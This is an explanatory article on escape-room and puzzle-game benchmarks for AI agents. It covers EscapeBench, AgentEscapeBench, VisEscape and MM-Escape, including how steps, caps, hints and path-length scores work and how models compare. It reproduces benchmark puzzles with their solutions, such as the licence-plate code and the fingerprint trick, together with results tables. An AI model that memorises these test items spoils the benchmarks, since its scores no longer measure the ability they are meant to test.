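# Escape-room and puzzle-game benchmarks for AI agents: length, size and what they measure

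## What is an escape-room or puzzle-game benchmark?

An escape-room benchmark tests whether an AI model can get out of a simulated locked room by searching it, collecting objects and working out how they fit together. Puzzle-game and adventure-game benchmarks set similar tasks in other forms, including whole commercial games. These benchmarks test an *agent*, which is an AI model, together with the software around it, that chooses actions one after another and receives the result of each. The simulated room or game is called the *environment*.

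For many of these benchmarks, researchers report each agent's *success rate*, the share of attempts that end in escape or completion, and the average number of steps it took. Suppose an agent escapes 60% of the time in an average of 40 steps on one benchmark, and 40% of the time in an average of 150 steps on another. The second benchmark isn't necessarily harder, because designers differ in what they count as a step, when they stop an attempt and how much help they give.

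### The loop of action and observation

In an escape-room or puzzle game, the agent receives an observation (a paragraph of text, a picture or a grid of colours), chooses one action, and gets a new observation that depends on that action. This repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of time. Some information appears only if the agent takes the right action, such as opening a drawer. By contrast, a fixed exam question gives the model all the information it will get at the start, and the model answers once.

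*TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018), which presents a program that generates text adventures for training agents, describes the loop formally as a partially observable Markov decision process. At turn *t* the environment is in a state *s*<sub>t</sub>, a complete record of the game that includes where each object is, what is locked and where the player is. The agent issues a command *c*<sub>t</sub>, and the environment moves to a new state with probability *T*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>, *c*<sub>t</sub>). The agent never sees the state itself, only an observation that depends on the new state and the command just given. The paper gives the example of a locked blue chest. It matters a great deal whether the agent has already come across a blue key, but the chest's description doesn't show this, so the agent has to use its history as well as the latest observation.

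Escape-room and puzzle games differ from the usual tests of long-context memory, in which a model looks for one planted fact in a long document. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a document stays the same throughout, whereas in a game the agent's own actions produce the text it must later search.

### A room with three objects

In an invented example, an agent starts in front of a locked door. The key is in a box beside the door, and the box has a four-digit keypad. The code, 4172, is written in small digits on the wall behind the agent. To prevent guessing, the designer has made the keypad reject every code until the agent has read the wall.

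One attempt at the room, from the start to success or cut-off, is an *episode*. A *step* is whatever unit of action the designer counts; here turning around, inspecting something, typing a code and picking up an object are one step each. The *reference solution* is the action sequence of a player who already knows the answer:

1. Turn around.
2. Inspect the writing.
3. Turn around.
4. Enter 4172 on the box.
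5. Take the key.
6. Use the key on the door.

The agent must use the code to open the box before it can get the key, and it must have the key before it can open the door. Steps that depend on earlier ones in this way form a *dependency chain*. Some designers use such chains to set the difficulty. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds each puzzle as a graph of linked tools and items, with 5 nodes at the easiest level and 25 at the hardest.

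A *checkpoint* is an action or event that every solution must include, and it lets researchers give partial credit. This room has four obvious ones: reading the code, opening the box, taking the key and opening the door. Every solution also includes the two turns, which a designer could count too, so the list is partly a matter of judgement. Phan and colleagues mark essential puzzles and story milestones in old adventure games, because the games' built-in points often reward exploration more than progress through the story.

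An agent that has never seen the room might do the following.

| Step | Action | Result | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the door | Locked | |
| 2 | Inspect the box | It has a four-digit keypad | |
| 3 | Enter 1234 | The box stays shut | |
| 4 | Enter 0000 | The box stays shut | |
| 5 | Turn around | A wall with small writing | |
| 6 | Inspect the writing | 4172 | First |
| 7 | Turn around | The door and the box | |
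| 8 | Enter 4127 | The box stays shut | |
| 9 | Turn around | A wall with small writing | |
| 10 | Inspect the writing | 4172 | |
| 11 | Turn around | The door and the box | |
| 12 | Enter 4172 | The box opens, with a key inside | Second |
| 13 | Open the door | Locked | |
| 14 | Take the key | The agent has the key | Third |
| 15 | Use the key on the door | The door opens | Fourth |

### Scoring the run

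The episode is a success, with four checkpoints out of four. The agent used 15 steps where 6 were needed, a ratio of 2.5.

Some of the nine extra steps were not mistakes. A careful newcomer would probably still try the door and look at the box before turning around, and would leave in eight steps, a ratio of about 1.3. The ratio partly measures not having known the answer, so researchers often add a *human baseline*, the result of people who played the same tasks. This baseline depends on who played and under what conditions. Guo and colleagues gave their players the same interface and feedback as the models. *EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024) recruited players who had nearly all played escape games before, with an average of 5.6 visits to real escape rooms.

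Success and length can also go into one number. *SPL*, or success weighted by path length, is a measure from research on robot navigation that Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *VisEscape*, apply to escape rooms. For *N* episodes it is

SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*<sub>i</sub> · *L*<sub>i</sub> / max(*P*<sub>i</sub>, *L*<sub>i</sub>)

where *S*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for an escape and 0 for a failure, *L*<sub>i</sub> is the length of the reference solution and *P*<sub>i</sub> is the number of steps the agent took. The run above earns 6/15, or 0.40. An agent that wastes nothing but escapes only 40% of the time also earns 0.40, so SPL on its own does not reveal which kind of agent produced it.

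All of this assumed that the agent had time to finish, but most designers set a *step cap*, the number of steps after which they stop an unfinished episode and score it as a failure. Some also give *hints* to an agent that has stopped making progress. The next table shows the same agent's scores under four sets of rules. In the third row, a hint after step 8 gives the agent the correct code and saves three steps. In the fourth, the keypad works from the start, so a player who knows the code needs only three steps, and reading the wall is no longer a checkpoint.

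| Rules | Outcome | Checkpoints | Steps used | Steps used ÷ steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 20, no hints | Escape | 4 of 4 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Cap of 12, no hints | Failure | 2 of 4 | 12 | Does not apply |
| Cap of 12, one hint | Escape | 4 of 4 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Cap of 20, keypad works from the start | Escape | 3 of 3 | 15 | 5.0 |

Real benchmarks differ at least this much in their step limits and hint rules. Lim and colleagues stop an episode at 300 steps, and Phan and colleagues at 500. To save money, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) stop at 100 in *TALES*, a collection of 122 text games. By then, even a player following the walkthrough could collect only 57% of the points in the hardest group of games. After 50 actions without progress, Qian and colleagues tell the agent where to go and what action to take there. Lim and colleagues give no hints in their main test, but give them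 after 30 steps in a separate test.

These rules change what an average step count means. Lim and colleagues count each failure as the maximum number of steps, so a model that never escapes averages 300 in their tables. Their average therefore depends on both how often an agent fails and how directly it succeeds. Under a cap of 20 steps, for example, an agent that always escapes in 15 and one that escapes in 10 half the time and fails otherwise both average 15. Qian and colleagues keep giving hints until the agent completes the game. Their step counts include no such failures but do include steps the agent took under instruction, so the two averages measure different quantities.

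A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it observations, memory and tools and passes on its actions. If the harness passed on only the latest observation, the model would see the door and the box after step 7, as at the start, and would no longer have the code. A harness with a notepad would keep it. Lim and colleagues pass on the last 20 observations and actions in their basic set-up, while Phan and colleagues keep the entire history. Phan and colleagues deliberately chose a plain harness, arguing that in well-known demonstrations of models playing Pokémon, the added summaries, route-finding tools and notepads made it hard to tell what the model itself could do.

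### Which abilities the run calls on

The agent needs *perception* at steps 5 and 6, when it must notice and read the small writing. This takes little effort in a text-only room, because the environment supplies the digits as characters. If the room is shown as a picture, a model can miss or misread the writing.

*Exploration* covers steps 1, 2 and 5. The instruction "escape the room" does not mention a wall, and the agent finds the code only by looking where it has no particular reason to. The two guesses at the keypad are also exploration, but they are unlikely to succeed because there are 10,000 possible codes.

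The agent needs *memory* to carry the digits from the wall to the box, since it cannot see both at once. The swapped last two digits at step 8 could equally be a failure of memory or a misreading at step 6. The log of actions is the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to run the room again with the number given as text to tell them apart.

*Reasoning* means connecting the pieces. The player has to infer, without being told, that the four digits belong to the four-digit keypad or that the key fits the door. People already have much of the everyday knowledge this takes. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a locked chest. A person expects that a key exists somewhere and makes a mental note to come back, while an agent without such background knowledge has no reason to prefer opening the chest to eating it. This fairly described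 agents that learned each game from scratch. Language models get much of this knowledge from their training text, which is one reason later designers looked for puzzles with less familiar solutions.

Cui and colleagues divide reasoning further into four kinds, and the small room involves all of them. Finding the way back to the wall is spatial reasoning. Expecting a keypad to need a code is deductive, because it applies a general rule. Concluding from two rejections that guessing is useless would be inductive. Checking that it has the key before trying the door again, which the agent failed to do at step 13, is what they call grounded reasoning. They concede that failures of grounded reasoning are hard to separate from the others. An agent that does not reach the next location may have planned a bad route, or it may have tried to walk between two places that do not connect. A single success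 rate combines all these failures, and even a full log only partly separates them.

### From Zork to games without instructions

These benchmarks descend from text adventures, in which the player reads a description and types commands such as "open mailbox". The best-known example, *Zork*, began on a mainframe computer in 1977, and Infocom sold it for home computers from 1980. In 2018 Côté and colleagues built a text-adventure generator for research that lets users set the number of rooms and the length of the quest. A year later Hausknecht and colleagues released Jericho, software that connects agents to adventures written by people, including *Zork*. Escape-room video games come instead from the free point-and-click browser games that spread in the early 2000s. From late 2024 researchers began building language-model benchmarks based on escape-room games, first in text and soon afterwards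 with images. By 2026 some benchmarks gave the agent no instructions, so it had to work out both the rules and the goal.

This history has led to four families of benchmark. The first is text escape rooms, including EscapeBench (Qian and colleagues), which is about unusual uses of objects, and AgentEscapeBench (Guo and colleagues), which is about long chains of software tools. The second is escape rooms for multimodal models, which take images, and sometimes sound, as well as text. VisEscape (Lim and colleagues, 2025) and MM-Escape (2025) belong to this family. The third is adventure games. TextQuests (Phan and colleagues) uses 25 Infocom text adventures, and FlashAdventure (2025) has agents play graphical adventure games, several of them room escapes, through the screen. The fourth is abstract games. ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives the agent a series of small games on a coloured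 grid, and the agent has to work out from its own moves how each one works and what counts as winning.

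## What do text-only escape rooms measure?

A text-only escape room demands little perception, so a failure has to come from exploration, memory, reasoning or a badly formed command. EscapeBench and AgentEscapeBench are both text-only, but they are difficult in different ways. In EscapeBench, an agent may have to discover that a bar of soap will loosen the rusty zip on a handbag. AgentEscapeBench describes what each tool does, but the agent has to carry the output of one tool to the right input of another, in rooms with up to 25 connected tools and items.

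### How an EscapeBench room works

Qian and colleagues took their rooms from existing online escape games. Eight annotators, all of whom had played such games, used the official solution guides to record the objects in each game and the logic that connects them. The engine has three kinds of component. A scene is a place, such as a hallway or the underside of a van, that connects to other scenes. An item is something in a scene that the agent can act on. A tool is something the agent can pick up and carry in a bag.

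Items and tools have states, and the right action moves them from one state to the next. One digital lock first requires a card. After the agent applies the card, the lock requires a four-digit password, and entering 1672 opens a cabinet door elsewhere. Among the tools, a rusty key stays invisible until the agent opens the chest that holds it, and it will not open the safe until the agent applies a lubricant.

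The agent has five actions:

- *Move* to a neighbouring scene.
- *Click* an item to examine or operate it.
- *Apply* a tool from the bag to an item.
- *Input* a string of letters and digits into an item.
- *Craft* a new tool by using one tool in the bag on another.

Each game has three difficulty versions with the same solution, differing only in wording. In one game, the agent has to fit a leather belt to a set of gears. The easy version's description says the belt would make a good transmission, and if the agent tries the wrong thing on the gears, the engine suggests assembling something to make the set complete. The normal version keeps that suggestion but describes only the belt's length, colour and toughness. The difficult version also removes the suggestion, so the agent learns only whether its action worked. Agents generally needed more hints in the harder versions, so EscapeBench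 scores depend partly on how much the descriptions give away.

### Two puzzles

In one puzzle the agent has a licence plate that reads "May California 2011", a magazine marked "CA 06" and a lock that takes eight digits. The intended reasoning is short:

1. CA stands for California, so the magazine supplies the number 06 for "California".
2. The year takes four of the eight digits and California takes two, which leaves two for "May".
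3. May is the fifth month, so it becomes 05.
4. In the order on the plate, the code is 05062011.

Qian and colleagues gave this puzzle to two 2024 models. GPT-4o found all three numbers but added the 06 at the end, giving 05201106. Llama 3.1 70B gave the right digits for a wrong reason, that California was the sixth issue of the magazine. Llama's answer would still open the lock, because the engine compares only the string.

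Another puzzle involves a pestle, a stick of chalk, some tape and a dirty mirror. The player has to grind the chalk to powder with the pestle, spread the powder on the mirror and blow off the excess. This reveals a fingerprint, which the player lifts with the tape and uses to unlock a safe. GPT-4o missed this combination and suggested a separate use for each object: drawing on the mirror with the chalk, cleaning it with the pestle and holding loose pieces together with the tape.

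### Hints, progress and errors

Hints eventually get every EscapeBench agent to the exit, so the main score is the number of hints per game. The table shows results for people and for some of the twelve models in the main test, all from 2024. "Progress" is the share of checkpoints and tools the player reached before the first hint.

| Player | Hints per game | Progress before first hint | Checkpoints that needed a hint |
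|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 59.7% | 12.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.0 | 29.0% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 10.3 | 24.8% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1 | 24.2% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.5 | 19.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.2 | 6.5% | 54.4% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. GPT-4o got only a quarter of the way through a game before its first hint, but it completed about three quarters of the checkpoints without one. This can happen because one hard puzzle early on ends the count of unaided progress, even if the agent could solve most of what follows. Qian and colleagues' headline result, 15% average progress without hints, matches the average of the progress column over all twelve models. This figure measures how far a model gets before it first gets stuck, and it understates how much of a game the model can solve.

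People also needed help, at about one checkpoint in eight. Most of them were experienced players, so the puzzles are hard enough to stop such players occasionally. Only a fifth of the players called themselves skilled, and their logs did not differ significantly from those of the others.

Most hints for checkpoints were for apply actions, which are also the most common. Relative to how often the games require each action, agents needed the most hints for input and craft. Qian and colleagues suggest that this is because agents can't guess a long code and crafting requires a new idea.

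They also describe four types of error, with an example of each:

- *Invalid action*: Qwen2.5 7B clicked on a decoration that was only part of the description. This was typical of the smallest models.
- *Useless repetition*: Llama 3.1 70B clicked on a magazine, nothing happened, and it clicked on the magazine again. All the models did this kind of thing.
- *Superficial attempt*: Gemini 1.5 Pro clicked once on a safe with a card slot and walked away, with the right card in its bag. This was more common in large models.
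- *Ignoring the description*: GPT-4o tried a bunch of keys on a licence plate that four screws held in place. This also occurred in all the models.

The paper gives no counts for these errors, so it isn't possible to say how many of GPT-4o's ten hints each type accounts for.

### Is "creativity" the right name?

Qian and colleagues present EscapeBench as a test of creativity, a term they take from Robert Sternberg's theory that intelligence has analytical, practical and creative parts. Some puzzles fit the term well. In one, the player chains an iron weight to a brush and drops it from above a fireplace to clear a blockage. An agent that associates each object only with its normal use is unlikely to think of this.

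The scoring fits the term less well. The engine accepts only the solutions that an annotator entered. Rubbing candle wax on the rusty zip is a good idea, but a player who tried it would get no credit unless the annotator had listed wax. An agent can also succeed without any insight by trying every combination. With six tools in the bag and four items in view, there are 24 ways to apply a tool to an item and 15 pairs of tools to craft with. An agent could try all 39 within the 50 actions it has before a hint. Some of the "creative" solutions are also well known. Dusting for fingerprints is common in detective fiction, so an agent could recall it from its training text.

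Other abilities also affect the hint count. The licence-plate puzzle requires decoding rather than an unusual use of an object. Repeating a failed click reflects poor record-keeping. The basic agent's memory holds only its last ten actions, so it can lose a clue it read earlier in another scene. GPT-4o needed 10.3 hints per game with the basic agent, but only 5.0 when the researchers added software that tracks unsolved tasks and prompts the model to consider uses for its tools.

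*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author as EscapeBench, makes a related criticism. It argues that earlier benchmarks, including EscapeBench, often put more weight on planning and reasoning than on discovering unusual uses. It defines creativity as producing solutions that are both novel and useful under constraints. Its own test involves no exploration. The model reads about a problem and a set of objects, with the physical properties of each part, and has to name the object, the part and the way to use it. For example, the hard, sharp tip of a key can cut open a sealed box. On average, the ten models tested chose the right object 51% of the time, and both the right object and the right part 19% of the time.

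This test isolates the unusual use of objects much better than an escape room, but it still accepts only one answer per problem. GPT-5.2 generated the problems by starting from a known use and writing a situation that calls for it. When GPT-5.2 then took the test, it found the intended object and part only 18% of the time, compared with 26% for the much smaller Qwen3 32B. Qian, Ha and colleagues conclude that strong general reasoning doesn't reliably carry over to finding new uses. Many of the problems may also have more than one sensible answer, although a language model screened them for this.

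EscapeBench's hint count is the number of times an agent went 50 actions without making progress as the designer defined it. Creative use of objects lowers the count, but so do careful reading, good records and systematic trial and error. The published results don't separate their effects.

### How AgentEscapeBench builds a room

AgentEscapeBench, by Guo and colleagues, has the narrower aim of testing whether an agent can carry intermediate results through a long dependency chain when it has no familiar routine to follow. Each room is a *directed acyclic graph*, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never loop back. The nodes are tools and items, and an arrow from one to another means that the second needs something the first produces.

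A program grows the graph backwards from the goal:

1. It picks a final tool at random from a library of templates and puts the inputs that this tool needs on a list.
2. It takes an input from the list and finds a source for it. The source is either a node already in the graph that produces the right type of output or a new node. The chance of trying to reuse an existing node starts at about 30% and rises towards 60% as the graph fills up.
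3. If it has added a new node, it puts that node's own inputs on the list too.
4. It rejects any arrow that would close a loop, and it stops when the graph has the chosen number of nodes.

A language model then supplies starting values for the inputs that still have no source. The program runs all the tools to obtain the single correct answer, and a language model writes a story around each node with clues about which nodes connect. Growing the graph backwards ensures that every node leads to the goal, directly or through others, whereas a graph grown forwards from the start could contain dead ends.

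Some nodes stay hidden until the agent opens a container or solves another node, so it can't plan the whole route through those rooms at the start. The tools are real functions that, for example, decrypt a message, unzip a file or find the shortest path through a network. After a failed call, the environment reports whether each input was right.

Guo and colleagues print a full run in which Claude Opus 4.6 solves a ten-node room. The agent first inspected all ten tools. It then removed hidden control characters from a password and used it to open a zip file, which contained a map of a network. The route across the network with the lowest total weight had a weight of 48291. The agent multiplied this by 1000832529, a checksum it had computed from another block of data, and got 48331203657939. It made no errors and submitted the right answer on its twelfth turn.

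This run also shows some limits of the design. When the agent inspected a tool, the description often named the tool that would supply each input, so much of the work was keeping track of connections it had already been given. Three of the ten tools needed nothing from the others, so the agent could run them straight away, and the longest chain was shorter than ten tools. Guo and colleagues describe their levels in terms of "dependency depth", but they control the number of nodes instead.

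The room also had a shortcut, and an agent that noticed it could have skipped several tools. The final tool raises one number to the power of another and takes the remainder after dividing by a third. The first number was 1, the greatest common divisor of two earlier results. Since 1 to any power is 1, the answer had to be 1.

### Success at 5 to 25 nodes

The next table gives the success rate, with the average share of nodes solved in brackets. Guo and colleagues tested sixteen models available by May 2026, but only the three strongest at 25 nodes.

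| Nodes | People | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.3% (96%) | 90.0% (93%) | 96.7% (92%) | 91.7% (94%) |
| 10 | 95.0% (94%) | 83.3% (86%) | 83.3% (83%) | 83.3% (89%) |
| 15 | 85.0% (92%) | 80.0% (86%) | 70.0% (78%) | 83.3% (89%) |
| 20 | 81.7% (90%) | 71.0% (86%) | 53.3% (67%) | 60.0% (82%) |
| 25 | 80.0% (86%) | 60.0% (82%) | 43.3% (71%) | 13.3% (74%) |

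At 15 nodes the best model was within two points of people, and at 25 nodes it was 20 points behind. The order of the models also changes with the size of the room. GPT-5.4 led at 5 nodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 15 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 20 and 25. (The paper's text has Claude ahead at every level above 5, but its own table shows a tie at 10 and Gemini in front at 15.)

In a few cells the success rate is higher than the share of nodes solved, because only the final answer counts towards success. An agent can therefore escape without solving every node, as the shortcut above would have allowed. In the larger rooms the success rate is much lower than the share of nodes solved. Gemini solved 74% of the nodes in 25-node rooms but escaped from 13.3% of the rooms. MiniMax-M2, a weaker model, solved 43% of the nodes in 20-node rooms and escaped from 5% of the rooms.

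Guo and colleagues looked for the causes in the logs of eleven models. Their *premature invocation rate* is the share of calls to dependent tools that an agent makes before it has solved everything those tools rely on. In 5-node rooms it was under 9% for most models. In 20-node rooms it was 17.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, 22.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 45.1% for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. Their *clue adherence rate* is the share of calls to dependent tools that use values from the tools meant to supply them. Most models scored between 77% and 90% at 5 nodes. At 20 nodes Gemini scored 52.6% and Claude 48.0%, while the weaker models fell below 20%, which means they were mostly guessing or using results from the wrong place.

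Guo and colleagues find that clue adherence matches the ranking of the top models more closely than anything else they measured. At 20 nodes, though, Gemini had higher adherence than Claude but escaped less often. The two measures overlap, because an agent that calls a tool too early can't yet have the right values for it. Both count calls, so an agent stuck on one tool lowers its score with each retry. Getting stuck may therefore cause some of the low adherence, rather than result from it.

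Some failures had little to do with long chains. GPT-5 (2025) succeeded in only 56.7% of the 5-node rooms, where it left out required inputs about three times per room. It was also the only model that regularly sent calls in the wrong format, so its score partly reflects trouble with an unfamiliar interface.

Guo and colleagues also argue that longer private reasoning doesn't help much, because DeepSeek's reasoning model averaged 59.6% and its ordinary chat model 63.8%. But the chat model was ahead only at 5 and 10 nodes. The two were level at 15, and the reasoning model was slightly ahead at 20, so the full table supports the argument less strongly than the averages suggest.

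### Why many solved parts can yield few escapes

Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of solving each node and needs all of them to escape. If the nodes are independent, its chance of escaping from a room with *N* nodes is

Pr(escape) = 0.98<sup>*N*</sup>

An agent that fails at one node in fifty has about a 60% chance of completing a 25-node room, because it must succeed at every node.

The formula gives 90%, 82%, 74%, 67% and 60% for the five room sizes, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90%, 83%, 80%, 71% and 60%. A small, steady failure rate would produce nearly the same decline, so Claude's scores don't imply a special weakness in large rooms. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores, by contrast, imply a per-node success rate that fell from about 98.3% at 5 nodes to 97.5% at 20 and only 92.2% at 25. One possible cause is the cap of 200 actions at 25 nodes, which may have stopped runs that Gemini could have finished,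 though the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

The share of nodes an agent solves depends on how they are connected. A success rate of 92.2% per node matches Gemini's escape rate at 25 nodes. An agent with that success rate would escape 13% of the time whether the nodes were independent or formed a single line in which the first failure ended the run. But it would solve 92% of the nodes on average in the first case and only 41% in the second. Gemini solved 74%, which is between the two, as expected in a graph where a failure blocks some branches and leaves others open.

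Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state the assumptions behind this kind of calculation. Each step has the same chance of success *p*, independently of the others, and the agent never corrects a mistake. The number of steps at which the success rate drops to *s* is then

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

The chance of success falls below one half at 35 steps when *p* = 0.98 and at 69 steps when *p* = 0.99, so halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, applies the same idea to tasks measured by how long they take a person.

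Real agents can do worse than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. The models had all the information and the plan, and most got the first step right almost every time. But the best model in this test, Qwen3 32B, working without written reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then varied the number of mistakes in the record of earlier turns, and models made more errors when the record contained more mistakes. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

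Agents can also do better on a long task than their results on its separate parts predict. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long series of calls to online services, where each part depends on earlier ones. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the parts when it did them separately, which predicts a success rate of about 35% for 20 parts in a row. Its actual rate was 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, since the long version skips some of the intermediate checks used in the separate versions. The paper attributes the rest to real competence.

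An agent's ability to recover from mistakes makes a large difference here, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the simple formula as only a baseline. It also cites an analysis of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely noticed their own errors. AgentEscapeBench makes recovery easier because the environment identifies wrong inputs. The 98% that fits Claude's results is therefore best read as the chance of getting a node right within the retries that the step cap allows.

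Such curves also don't reliably show how the failure rate changes during a run. Ord concluded in 2026 that agents' failure rates probably fall as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies that comparing short tasks with long ones can't establish this, because the tasks differ. The same problem applies to people's results in AgentEscapeBench, where success fell by ten points between 10 and 15 nodes but by less than two between 20 and 25. People who get deep into a room may make fewer mistakes, or the 25-node rooms may happen to be easier for their size. Repeated attempts at the same room would help to distinguish these explanations, but Guo and colleagues ran each model once per room.

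Length alone doesn't explain the failures. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 with extended reasoning could carry out over 2,100 steps in the running-total task. In AgentEscapeBench, GPT-5 escaped from 20% of the 20-node rooms. The two tests may have used different settings, and GPT-5's formatting errors account for some of the difference. But in the running-total task the model is given its plan, while an agent in an escape room has to work out where to use each result and discovers some of the tools only along the way.

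### A sign of movement from a home-made game

The EscapeBench scores above come from 2024 models, and the AgentEscapeBench scores come from models available by May 2026. One small piece of evidence comes from a later model. In August 2026 a hobbyist, derekjames, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, reported that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had finished a text game that no earlier model he tried had finished. The game has ten rooms, and the player needs three keys to leave.

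In the hardest puzzle, a room rotates when the player turns a crank two rooms away. The player hears grinding through the wall and has to go and see what has changed. To get the keys, the player also has to put out a torch to see glowing moss, focus a lantern's light through a magnifying glass, and ring a bell near a secret compartment. These puzzles are more like those in EscapeBench than those in AgentEscapeBench, because the player isn't told what the objects are for.

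The agent solved the rotating room partly by luck. It suspected that the crank opened a lock in another room, but when it went to check, the lock was unchanged. On the way back it noticed that a new passage had opened, and it correctly revised its explanation of what the crank did. It went through three wrong ideas and seven failed turns with the magnifying glass. It took 76 turns in total, compared with 48 for perfect play.

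This is a minor result because it rests on one completed run of one short game, and the same person wrote the game and the harness. He had improved the harness over four months, adding a map, a list of hypotheses to test and a diagram of causes and effects, and he changed it again the night before the successful run. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, had worked out the rotating room in two of three attempts without finishing the game. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the last changes to the harness, and the post reports no run of Fable 5 with those changes.

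## What changes when the agent has to see or hear the room?

When a room is shown as a picture instead of described in text, the agent has to notice a key before it can reason about it. In a simulated 3D room, it may also have to walk to the key and aim at it. Sound adds clues that the agent can't see. VisEscape, MM-Escape, EscapeCraft-4D and VirtualEnv combine these demands in different ways. The newest model tested on any of them is Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from late 2025.

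### VisEscape: still pictures and a list of actions

VisEscape is the closest of the four to a text room. Lim and colleagues tell the agent only to escape, then show it a still view of part of the room and a list of the actions available there. The agent picks an action and gets the next view. It moves between three kinds of view by choosing from the list, so it never has to steer or aim.

The rooms in VisEscape run on a *state machine*. As in EscapeBench, the right action moves an object from one state to the next, for example a drawer from locked to closed. But a VisEscape agent has to see what has changed, whereas an EscapeBench agent reads about it.

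The rooms also contain visual quizzes, whose answers depend on details in a picture. One quiz uses cans and another a polygon. The agent first has to get the facts from the image, whereas EscapeBench's licence-plate puzzle provided its facts as text.

Lim and colleagues mark checkpoints in each room to measure how far an agent gets, which is important because agents rarely escaped. Without help, every model tested escaped in fewer than 10% of attempts, while people escaped in 82.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, escaped in 6.3% (another table in the paper gives 6.7%). The models differed considerably in how far they got, though this is hardly reflected in their escape rates. Adding memory and reasoning software raised the scores.

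Most of the failures came at the visual quizzes. Failing a quiz is a failure of perception only if the agent misread the picture. The agent may instead have read the picture correctly but missed the rule, or not connected the quiz with something it saw in another view.

It's also possible for models to solve many of the obstacles and still have an escape rate near zero. An agent that passed each of four hard obstacles half the time would escape in about 6% of attempts, by the same calculation as for AgentEscapeBench's long chains.

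### MM-Escape: walking, turning and aiming

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EscapeCraft*, let the agent move freely. EscapeCraft is a simulator that generates furnished 3D rooms, such as kitchens and bedrooms, and MM-Escape is the benchmark they built with it. At each step the agent receives a picture of what is in front of it, the result of its last interaction and a list of the items in its bag. It can then:

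- move forwards or backwards by up to 10 metres
- turn left or right, or tilt its view up or down, by a chosen angle
- turn towards a point in the picture by giving the point's coordinates
- grab whatever is at the centre of the picture, which a red dot marks
- use an item from the bag, type a password or read a note

The agent can combine several of these actions in one step. A grab works only if the red dot is on the object and the agent is close enough, so an agent that has recognised the key can still fail to pick it up.

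In one successful run, Gemini 1.5 Pro spent many of its steps moving and looking around. It turned on the spot for the first four steps, then went towards the tables and found the key by looking down at one of them. By step 10 it was close to the door, but at step 14 it was still turning and tilting its view to find it. In VisEscape, the model would choose each of these movements from a list.

### The prop chain

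A *prop* is an object the agent needs to get out, such as a key or a note with a password. Wang and colleagues define each game by a *prop chain*, a list of props in the order the agent must obtain them, ending with the exit. For each prop, the chain records what unlocks it, what it contains and whether it is visible from the start. The simulator then places the visible props in the room among ordinary furniture.

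The chain's length sets the difficulty:

- *Level 1*: the agent needs no props. It finds the door and interacts with it.
- *Level 2*: the agent needs either a key or a password to open the door.
- *Level 3*: the agent needs both a key and a password.

One version of level 3 works as follows.

| Prop | Where it is | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|---|
| First note | In the room | Picks it up and reads the password |
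| Box | In the room, locked | Enters the password |
| Key | In the box | Uses it on the door |
| Second note | In the box | Reads part of a background story (optional) |

In the other version, the agent needs the key before the password. An agent that tries a locked object too early gets a message naming the type of item it needs, so it rarely has to guess what a prop is for. These puzzles are short and conventional compared with EscapeBench's fingerprint or AgentEscapeBench's networks of 25 tools and items. Level 1 is hardly a puzzle, and failing it means the agent couldn't find a door, reach it or aim at it.

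### Three scores

The *escape rate* is the success rate under another name. Wang and colleagues also define two scores for what happens along the way:

Prop gain = props obtained / props in the chain

Grab success rate = successful grabs / all attempted grabs

Opening a box or a door counts as a grab. Suppose an agent in a level 2 room grabs ten times. One grab gets the key, one opens the door and the other eight hit nothing useful. Its prop gain is 100% and its grab success rate is 20%. If it had found the key but never opened the door, its prop gain would still be 100%, but it would not have escaped.

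An agent may have a low grab success rate because it aims badly, stands too far away or tries objects that don't do anything. It may also be grabbing at everything on purpose, which is a reasonable way to search if a failed grab uses only one step.

### GPT-4o fell from 100% to 71%

The table gives the results for people and seven models from 2024 and early 2025.

| Player | Escape rate, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Prop gain, level 3 | Grab success rate, level 3 |
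|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 72.7% | 71.4% | 90.0% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.8% | 54.5% | 46.8% | 74.5% | 10.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.7% | 45.5% | 39.6% | 54.8% | 16.2% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 91.9% | 45.5% | 9.5% | 33.3% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 63.6% | 0% | 0% | 27.3% | 3.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 18.2% | 0% | 9.5% | 18.2% | 2.7% |
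| Phi-3 Vision | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

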